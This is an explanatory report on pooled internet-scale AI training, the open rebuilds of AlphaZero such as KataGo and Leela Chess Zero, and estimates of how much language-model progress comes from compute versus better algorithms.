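Even so, every participant needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues expected each one to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that renting that much hardware costs about $50 an hour, so almost nobody can join. He has an interest in this argument because his company, Macrocosmos, is building a system that avoids the problem by splitting the model.

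When developers split a model, each participant holds only some of its layers. One machine runs the text through its layers and sends the result to the next machine, and the corrections travel back the same way. These intermediate results are also large. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. At 100 million bits per second, passing one result to the next layer takes 5 seconds, and a full pass through the model takes about three minutes. Training requires hundreds of thousands of passes. Pluralis Research, the company where Snewin works, redesigned the model so that its intermediate results fit into far fewer numbers, which cuts each transfer from 5 seconds to 0.05.

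Splitting a model across machines works better when the model is larger. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than pretraining because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which participants can do without contacting each other. They need a fairly recent copy of the model, but it can be a few training steps out of date. Volunteers generated games for the open Go and chess programs Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero in much the same way. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run by the company Prime Intellect, more than 800 nodes took part, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

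Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, so the run added a last stage of training to a model that a large company had paid for. That stage may not have improved the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they say that problems with reinforcement learning in general could be the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a later and larger model, in a central cluster.

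### The largest runs so far

In 2021, Diskin and colleagues trained a language model with 40 participants. Early runs like this were useful to people without their own cluster. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions one that volunteers finished in 22 days on consumer hardware. The same run would have taken more than three months on a standard server with eight V100 chips.

Later runs were much larger. The table lists pretraining runs from 2024 to 2026, with compute calculated at six FLOP per parameter per token.

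| Run | Developer | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
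| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |

Pluralis had also trained an earlier 8-billion-parameter model by the end of 2025, whose training compute Epoch AI puts between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Covenant-72B used the most compute of the runs in the table. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and an average update combined the work of about 17. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, which had a much smaller model but compressed its updates less.

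Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B, and a blockchain-based system rewarded participants for useful work. To catch cheats, the system checked whether a participant's update improved the model on small samples of text. Each participant was also assigned part of the training data, and lost points if their update helped more with random text than with the assigned text, because they had probably copied someone else's work.

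Covenant-72B performed about as well as much older models trained on central clusters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, it got 67.1% and Meta's Llama 2 70B got 65.6%. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. Meta trained Llama 2 on almost twice as many tokens, but Covenant AI had access to better training data. INTELLECT-1 got only 32.7% on MMLU, and Consilience 40B did no better than guessing.

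Llama 2 came out in July 2023, 32 months before Covenant-72B, and performed well below GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best pooled model was therefore much further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models are. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but used only about a 700th of the compute. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days because of the cost. By then, the company had shown that it could train a model split into 16 parts at about 65% of data-centre speed. The run used 48 A100 chips in five US data centres, so it did not test whether owners of home computers could do the same. In June 2025, Macrocosmos had tried to let anyone join a 15-billion-parameter run, but the system failed almost immediately under overload and deliberate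 attacks. The company spent most of the following year on experiments with much smaller models.

Pluralis-8B is a better test of ordinary hardware. Over 40 days, 330 nodes took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model learned almost as well as one that Pluralis trained centrally. For the same raw computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100 chips.

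The total compute was still small. Avraham and colleagues report a speed of about 170,000 tokens per second, or 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. About 35 H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed could match that. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour per H100, the run would have cost roughly $40,000 to $90,000 in a data centre. On the same assumptions, Covenant-72B would have cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million. Pooling spared the organisers that expense, but companies such as Moonshot can easily afford it.

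Other projects are at an earlier stage. CrowdGPT has published an untrained model with 657 million parameters for volunteers to train together. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes an April 2026 plan for a far larger run on the network that trained Covenant-72B. As Orion-100B shows, the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how much training a model will get.

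### How long catching up would take

At the end of 2025, the largest central runs, such as xAI's for Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest pooled runs. Pooled runs had been growing much faster, however. Epoch AI estimates that their compute had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for leading models was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes after

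ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, so a pooled run would match the largest central run in FLOP in the middle of 2031. It would still train a worse model, and making up for a sixfold penalty would take another 1.3 years at the same rates.

The 20-fold growth rate may be out of date, because it includes the first few years, when the runs were tiny. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, compute grew about eightfold in 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. Compute at the leading labs is growing at least that fast, so the gap would never close at that rate. Two runs are too few to show a new trend, but the later runs in the table, Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B, both used much less compute than Covenant-72B.

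The leading open-weight models are a much closer target. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 20 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Pooled runs would reach that amount in one year at their long-term growth rate, or in just under two at the recent rate. But companies that release open-weight models are also scaling up. Kimi K3 took about 40 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, if the rough estimate is right.

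### How large a pool could become

Growth also depends on how much hardware people are willing to contribute. Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far, and at its peak it was faster than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. At that speed, 100 days of work comes to

(2.43 × 10¹⁸) × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which happens to equal the estimate for GPT-4. Covenant-72B's settings imply an average speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so Folding@home at its peak was about 35 times as fast.

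The same volunteers' computers would do less useful work in a training run. Kryś and colleagues warn against translating Folding@home's speed directly into AI training, because the two kinds of computation are so different. Folding@home's computers also didn't need to synchronise. If training were six times less efficient than in a central cluster, the 100-day run would be equivalent to only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in such a cluster, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1 took. But home graphics cards have become much faster since 2020.

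Bitcoin suggests that pooled networks could grow larger. Its network does about 943 quintillion calculations, known as hashes, every second. Equipment that does one quintillion hashes per second costs about $30 million, so the whole network's equipment is worth nearly $30 billion. Bitcoin's machines cannot train language models, but Epoch AI estimates that the same money could pay for an AI data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run, six times what Grok 4 took. Miners bought their machines because the network pays them. A pooled AI project would need to offer comparable rewards to attract $30 billion of hardware, and most of its contributors would then be investors rather than volunteers.

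The world certainly has enough hardware. At the end of 2025, all AI chips combined had the computing power of about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre had the equivalent of about 300,000. If owners lent out 2% of the total, a pooled project would have more computing power than that data centre. But most owners have other uses for their chips, and a project can reach only some of the idle ones.

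Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that pooled networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. It thinks training at the scale of the leading labs is technically feasible over the internet, but doubts that pooled projects will gather enough hardware for it this decade.

The leading labs can also use the methods for slow connections. Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and use "decentralised" for runs on hardware that a community contributes. A company can install fast connections between its own data centres and does not have to guard against cheating, so it loses less efficiency than volunteers do.

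### Donated chips and public supercomputers

Some open developers get compute from a donor or a government. BLOOM's developers trained it on a French public supercomputer, and the Swiss consortium behind Apertus also used public machines. EleutherAI trained one of its larger models on chips that a cloud company provided. In each case, the training ran on a large machine with fast internal connections, so it avoided the efficiency losses of pooling compute over the internet.

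The Marin project, which began at Stanford University, shows how much a single donor can contribute. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, gave the project the compute to train a model with 535 billion parameters, of which the model uses 23 billion for any one token. Marin had trained earlier models on chips that Google donated. Open Athena, a non-profit, employs the engineers who work on Marin full-time, and it scheduled pretraining to end on 1 December 2026.

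Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the run at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each for about three months. That is nearly six times the compute used for Covenant-72B and almost half that used for Kimi K2.5. A single gift therefore provided more compute than any pooled run in the table used.

Marin relies on outsiders to help improve its methods, but it depends on a few large donors for compute. The project publishes its code, data, decisions and failed experiments during training so that anyone can spot mistakes or suggest improvements. Before the main run, the team trained four smaller models with about 1% of the final compute, noticed signs of instability and changed the training method. Outsiders can help with this sort of work without owning any of the chips.

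### How much pooled compute can explain

The runs in the table add up to about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. Even if all that compute had gone into a single model with no loss of efficiency, the run would have been small by the standards of the leading open-model companies.

Those companies also could not easily have used pooled compute in secret. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would need about twelve times as much compute as Covenant-72B used, which means recruiting many more participants or keeping them for years. The known training methods also point to central clusters. Avraham and colleagues describe how DeepSeek designed V3's training around the fast links between chips in its own cluster, and limited how the model routes tokens to suit those links.

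Pooled hardware therefore explains almost none of the performance of the leading open-weight models, so the factor of 2.5 to 6 that remained after comparing DeepSeek-R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet must come from something else. A large pool of volunteers could still matter if it used its compute more efficiently than a company did. The open rebuilds of DeepMind's game-playing programs are one way to test this.

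## What did the open rebuilds of AlphaZero need, more compute or better methods?

In October 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI lab, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from the rules alone and became stronger than any human. Two months later it described AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method to also learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind published the method but not the code or the trained networks, so anyone who wanted such a program had to rebuild it. Facebook, a crowd of volunteers and a researcher with fewer than 30 graphics chips all did this for Go. They had the same goal but very different hardware, so comparing their results is a fairly direct test of how much compute and methods each contribute.

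All of these programs train by self-play. A neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and how likely the current player is to win. A search uses those estimates to look ahead through hundreds of continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked by itself. The program plays games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the eventual winner. The improved network plays the next batch of games. Playing the games takes far more computation than learning from them. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for playing and 64 for training.

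### Four projects with one goal

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had already written a Go program called Leela, calculated what a rebuild would take within days of DeepMind's announcement. His graphics card needed about 9.3 seconds per move, and AlphaGo Zero had played 29 million games. Assuming 200 moves per game, Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, got

(29 × 10⁶) × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 1,700 years

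He expected about 10 volunteers to join, or 80 with luck, so the work would still take 20 to 170 years. "Someone please tell me I missed a factor ..." he wrote. He and others on the mailing list soon cut the estimate by a factor of 32 by planning for a smaller network and shorter searches. The resulting project, Leela Zero, started with small networks and moved to larger ones as each stopped improving. Even with these reductions in computation, volunteers took more than a year to bring it to top strength.

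Facebook had enough hardware to copy DeepMind's method without shortcuts. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a 16-day training run on 2,000 V100 GPUs, Nvidia's data-centre graphics chips, with the final network taken from shortly before the end. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and 980 of 998 games against Leela Zero as it stood in April 2018. Leela Zero, a volunteer project with less compute, later overtook ELF OpenGo, but it did so after training partly on games played by networks that Facebook had released.

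David Wu, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo with GPUs his employer provided. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo passed ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on about 27 V100s.

| Project | Developer | Hardware for the run | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | DeepMind | 5,000 TPUs | about 3 days | 41 TPU-years |
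| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | 2,000 GPUs | 13 to 14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | volunteers | donated GPUs | over a year | about 10 times KataGo's, at equal strength |
| KataGo | Wu, Jane Street | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

TPUs and GPUs are different chips, so AlphaZero's total can't be compared directly with the others. The Leela Zero figure is Wu's rough estimate from the games its volunteers had played, some of which were no longer available. ELF OpenGo and KataGo ran on the same type of chip, which makes theirs the best comparison:

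(2,000 × 13.5 days) ÷ (27 × 19 days) = 27,000 ÷ 513 ≈ 53

Wu also estimated the computation that went into each program's games, independent of hardware, and again found a roughly 50-fold difference. KataGo was slightly stronger too, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs searched equally far.

### Where KataGo's saving came from

Some of the saving came from playing fewer games. ELF OpenGo had played roughly 17 million games by its final network, and KataGo played 4.2 million. That accounts for a factor of four, so each of ELF OpenGo's games must have taken about 13 times as much chip time as one of KataGo's. ELF OpenGo used its full-size network throughout and searched 1,600 steps for every move. KataGo used smaller networks for the first week, played many of its games on smaller boards, and averaged about 400 search steps per move for most of the run.

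KataGo could play games faster because Wu varied how thoroughly it searched from turn to turn. A game has only one result, so a network needs many games to learn which positions are winning. It also needs long searches to learn which moves are good, but those make each game slow. KataGo searched thoroughly on a random quarter of its turns, trained only on those turns, and played the rest quickly.

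Wu tested this and five other changes with ablations, experiments that leave out one component to measure what it contributed. Each ablation ran for about two days. The last column of the table shows how many times as long training took without each change.

| Change | Type | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Search thoroughly on only a quarter of turns | general | 1.37 |
| Make the search try unlikely moves, then remove the bad ones from the training data | general | 1.25 |
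| Give each part of the network a summary of the whole board | general | 1.60 |
| Train the network to predict the opponent's reply too | general | 1.30 |
| Train it to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board | Go-specific | 1.65 |
| Supply facts about the position, such as which stones are easy to capture | Go-specific | 1.55 |

The four general changes multiply to 3.56 and the two Go-specific ones to 2.56, so together they make

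3.56 × 2.56 ≈ 9.1

Predicting the score and the owner of each point was the largest single factor. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner of the board, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but a wrong prediction about who would own that corner does. Wu counts this method as Go-specific but thinks that, in general, when an outcome is the sum of many parts, a network learns faster if it has to predict the parts as well.

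The ablations explain a factor of 9.1 out of 53, which leaves a factor of nearly 6 unexplained. Wu suspects that the short ablations understate the gains, because several changes were still becoming more useful when he stopped the runs. He attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering. The gradual increase in network size, which he did not test separately, may also have helped. Leela Zero's networks also grew gradually, and KataGo's advantage over Leela Zero was about tenfold, close to the 9.1 from the ablations.

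Most of these ideas already existed in some form. Facebook researchers had used the opponent's reply in an earlier Go program, and another group had trained a network on human games to predict scores and ownership. Wu presents only the first two changes in the table as new techniques. His main contribution was being the first to find out which ideas worked in self-play and to combine them.

The 50-fold saving overstates how far ahead of a leading lab an open developer can get through better methods, because neither the ELF OpenGo team nor the AlphaZero team was mainly trying to save compute. ELF OpenGo was meant to copy AlphaZero faithfully, and AlphaZero first showed that one general method could master three games. The saving also depends on how strong the program has to become. In an early blog post for Jane Street, Wu put it at almost 100-fold over Leela Zero for parts of the early training,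 but only about fivefold for reaching the level of a strong professional.

### What KataGo did with more compute

Wu kept improving the methods after 2019. According to KataGo's training history, a new run that began in December 2019 matched the 19-day run in 12 to 14 days, and the project estimates that it learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently. The new run lasted about five months and used up to 46 GPUs. By the end it was more than 700 Elo stronger. Elo is a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for each loss.

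The whole run took about 18 GPU-years, based on the number of GPUs in each phase. That is 13 times as much as the 2019 run but a quarter of what ELF OpenGo used. Better methods let KataGo match its predecessors with little compute, and it then far surpassed them by using more.

Volunteers have continued KataGo's training since November 2020. By late 2022, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), training the latest networks had taken over 15,000 V100 GPU-days. By spring 2026, KataGo's website listed 1,385 contributors and 93.4 million games, but the top five contributors had supplied 37% of those games, and a single user had supplied 60% of the most recent week's games.

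An outside researcher, sponsored by a company, made the strongest network with a reliable rating at that time. The researcher trained it mostly on the volunteers' published games, using a new optimizer (the procedure that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters). A new optimizer had a similar effect on the same researcher's program for Pente, another board game. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of katagomo* reports that this program, derived from KataGo, gained 50 Elo when its network was retrained with an optimizer called Muon.

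In July 2026, KataGo's developers added support for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all the project's earlier networks. So after years of pooled compute, the project was still gaining from better methods, and the people who found them could reuse the games that volunteers had already played.

### Leela Chess Zero and the Chessformer

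Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero for chess too. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Gary Linscott adapted Leela Zero's code for chess and announced the project in early 2018. Volunteers' computers download the latest network, have it play against itself and upload the results to a server, which trains the next network. In May 2019, Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, by 53½ to 46½ in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. It won again in April 2020.

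Not all of KataGo's methods transferred to chess. Smith (2021) urged Leela Chess Zero's developers on the project's forum to copy them and hoped for a tenfold speed-up. Another member replied that predicting who will own each point, as KataGo does, makes sense in Go, where stones stay in place, but has no obvious equivalent in chess, where pieces move. Someone else recalled that a rival program, Scorpio, had gained little from extra facts about the position. Leela Chess Zero had already added one comparable prediction, the number of moves left in the game, but had no experiments to show whether it helped.

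The improvement that did help was designed for chess. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. That suits Go better than chess, where a bishop can attack from the far corner of the board. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, instead used a transformer, which can relate any two squares directly. Their 6-million-parameter network was nearly 500 Elo stronger than AlphaZero's when choosing moves without search, and it used an eighth of the computation per position.

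In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) improved the design further. Their network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts how strongly it connects them depending on the position, for example by emphasising king moves late in the game. They put a version with 191 million parameters into Leela Chess Zero and played it against the same program with an older convolutional network of 195 million parameters. Over 2,000 games at each of three speeds, the new network was 105 to 112 Elo stronger. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo in the 14 months of work between versions 16 and 17.

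The two networks are the same size, but the older one may have trained on different games or for less time. Monroe and colleagues ran a cleaner test on small networks that they trained in the same way. A network using their method for representing positions matched one using a standard method with 62% of the computation, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.6. The 100-Elo advantage therefore probably reflects better design, but differences in training may account for part of it.

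The new networks' better architecture got more out of their training games, but the networks also depended on the large amount of compute already used to play those games. Playing the training games takes by far the most compute of any part of AlphaZero's method, and Monroe and colleagues skipped it by reusing games from a Leela Chess Zero run of April 2024. The largest network in the 2024 paper had trained on 500 million such games, 17 times as many as AlphaGo Zero played.

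### How Stockfish uses pooled compute to find better methods

Stockfish's volunteers instead help test ideas. A developer submits new code to Fishtest, the project's testing network, and volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one. Developers can then see from the results whether the change made Stockfish stronger.

The Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes for version 15, released in 2022, and kept the best 200, about 1.5%. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year to test them. The new version was 36 Elo stronger than the previous one, so each change kept added about 0.2 Elo on average.

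Finding gains this small takes a lot of compute. A version that is 1 Elo stronger scores only 50.14% against its predecessor. If half the games are draws, the result of a single game typically differs from the average by about 0.35 points. To tell the gain from luck with reasonable confidence, developers need about

(2 × 0.35 ÷ 0.00144)² ≈ 240,000 games

Few programmers could run that many games at home for every idea. By 2023, Stockfish's developers could use tens of thousands of processor cores at once. Fishtest is an example of what the Google researcher predicted in the 2023 memo, that small improvements from many contributors would add up. Stockfish's developers use the pooled compute to find better methods, so the engine's progress depends on both.

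Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network that runs fast on ordinary processors, and it also borrows from Leela Chess Zero to train that network. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had begun using the project's training data, which anyone may use under an open licence. Stockfish 18 could draw on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, and for version 19 the Stockfish team used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions.

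This is a form of distillation, yet Stockfish has stayed ahead of its source in the championship. It retook the title from Leela Chess Zero in 2020, before it began using the data, and by February 2026 it had won the last six finals between the two (Rebel, 2026, *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*). The comparison isn't entirely even, because Stockfish runs on CPUs and Leela Chess Zero on GPUs, and chess programmers disagree about what counts as equal hardware. Networks with the Chessformer design have also helped Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish in three shorter tournaments. Still, a developer can learn from a rival's outputs and stay ahead of it by combining them with something the rival lacks, in this case a much faster search.

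### What carries over to language models

Self-play games are easy to split among many computers. Of ELF OpenGo's roughly 2,000 GPUs, 8 trained the network and the rest played games. Reinforcement learning for language models splits up in a similar way, but pretraining does not.

Experiments also took little compute. KataGo's 19-day run used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming its V100 GPUs ran at a quarter of their peak speed. That is roughly a four-thousandth of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Wu could try out an idea in two days on a few dozen GPUs. Stockfish's network is even smaller, and in 2021 its developers could train a good one in a couple of hours. Tests of new methods for large language models can take far more compute, which limits how many ideas an outsider can check.

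The exact score matters at least as much. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so a project can accept a stranger's change without trusting the stranger's judgment or arguing about what counts as better. Language-model developers have something similar for mathematics problems with known answers and for programs that either pass their tests or fail. They have nothing like it for most other tasks, and models can be tuned to score well on their public benchmarks. Even an exact score can hide weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained specifically to exploit KataGo's mistakes, which beat KataGo despite its superhuman rating.

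The people who rebuilt AlphaZero also started with a published method, though it left out some details. Tian and colleagues had to choose their own value for a constant that balances exploring new moves against using known good ones, and DeepMind had not stated how many past games AlphaZero kept for training. The leading labs publish much less about their current models, so open developers have more to work out for themselves.

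The biggest difference between catching up with AlphaZero and catching up with language models is that AlphaZero's published results were a fixed target. Wu could take two years to reach that level with a fiftieth of Facebook's compute. But the leading labs release stronger language models every few months and can adopt any method that open developers publish. KataGo's own later runs combined good methods with more chips. If DeepMind had done the same, training a new Go program with KataGo's methods on 5,000 TPUs, KataGo would have lost its efficiency advantage, and DeepMind would still have had far more hardware.

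## How much of language-model progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms?

The effects of compute and methods are harder to separate for language models than for Go programs, because a new language model that beats an old one has usually had both more training compute and better methods. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by fitting equations to the results of past models and by training small models with old and new methods.

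### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, which predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trains on:

L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the results.

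To represent better methods, they multiplied the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. A newer model then behaves like an older one with more parameters and more data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. If better methods doubled both the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

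They, too, found that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), or falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models.

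Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total gain that this work implies for 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. That corresponds to about nine and a half years of halving every eight months, and a full eleven years would give 93,000-fold. Training compute grew about 10-million-fold over roughly the same period. Measured in factors of ten, better methods therefore supplied

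4.3 ÷ (4.3 + 7) ≈ 38%

of the growth in effective compute, and more hardware and longer training supplied the rest.

The estimate leaves out post-training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, even though the algorithm explanation is about differences between developers. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, objects that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, Epoch AI reports. The true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

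Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the level of performance chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to classify images halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every three weeks for 88% accuracy.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark results instead of loss, which let them include some of the gains from post-training. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the ECI. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

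score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The number k indicates how much capability additional compute buys, and b indicates how good the methods are. To estimate k without mixing in better methods, they compared models of different sizes within a family that shared the same methods and data. Only three families had enough data: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

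e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. With its confidence intervals, the estimate ranges from no saving at all to 50-fold, depending on the family.

These numbers also give a rough split of the best models' progress between compute and better methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 a year to capability. Better methods add about 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 a year by which the best models improved. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of k.

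| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving in compute | Share of progress from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 67% |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 6-fold | 52% |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7-fold | 37% |

The last row probably understates the contribution of methods, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a simple comparison attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues also distrust the Llama 3.1 figure, but found no good reason to exclude it. Methods probably contributed between a third and two thirds of the progress.

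Two possible distortions were small in this data. The main estimate excludes models that the researchers knew were distilled, and including them lowered the yearly saving only from sixfold to fivefold. Models also appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements than on benchmarks they don't, but that difference is less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

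### What experiments can account for

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 |
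| AdamW optimizer | turns errors into changes to the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | gives the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | shapes each artificial neuron's output | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | set how large the changes are over the course of training | under 1.05 |

None of these changes saved half the compute, and the gains didn't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the results of the separate ablations gave 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it. Multiplying separate ablations can therefore exaggerate the total, so the ninefold figure for KataGo may be too high.

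The largest change in the period was the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can relate any two tokens directly. At this small scale, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, with all the tested components included. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other research for three things they could not easily test. These were mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, better data, and better ways of dividing text into tokens:

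7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That leaves a factor of about 290 to explain.

They propose that much of the gain came from scale-dependent improvements, so they write the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given level of performance, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). For a scale-dependent improvement, f grows with C.

To find out which methods were scale-dependent, they trained models of several sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitted curves to the results. The loss above the unavoidable minimum was

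LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067
Early transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089
Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the components added since 2017 help about equally at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so it falls further behind as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that compute, the early transformer's loss is 0.81 above the minimum. By the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, which is about 1,400 times as much, close to the 1,309 times that Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

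They divide that number between two changes. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for the remaining factor of 3.7. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their advice, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that parameters and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The earlier advice did no harm in small models but wasted a lot of compute in large ones. The actual saving may have been smaller than 3.7 times, because it is unclear how many developers had followed that advice.

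The remaining methods multiply the gain by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress in methods may have amounted to about a 20-fold improvement. That is less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over a decade, with chips doubling in power every two years.

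These totals rest on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of the study projected results across about five orders of magnitude, and that the way gains depend on scale might change at larger scales. Varying the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to 25% in either direction, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put far more work into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

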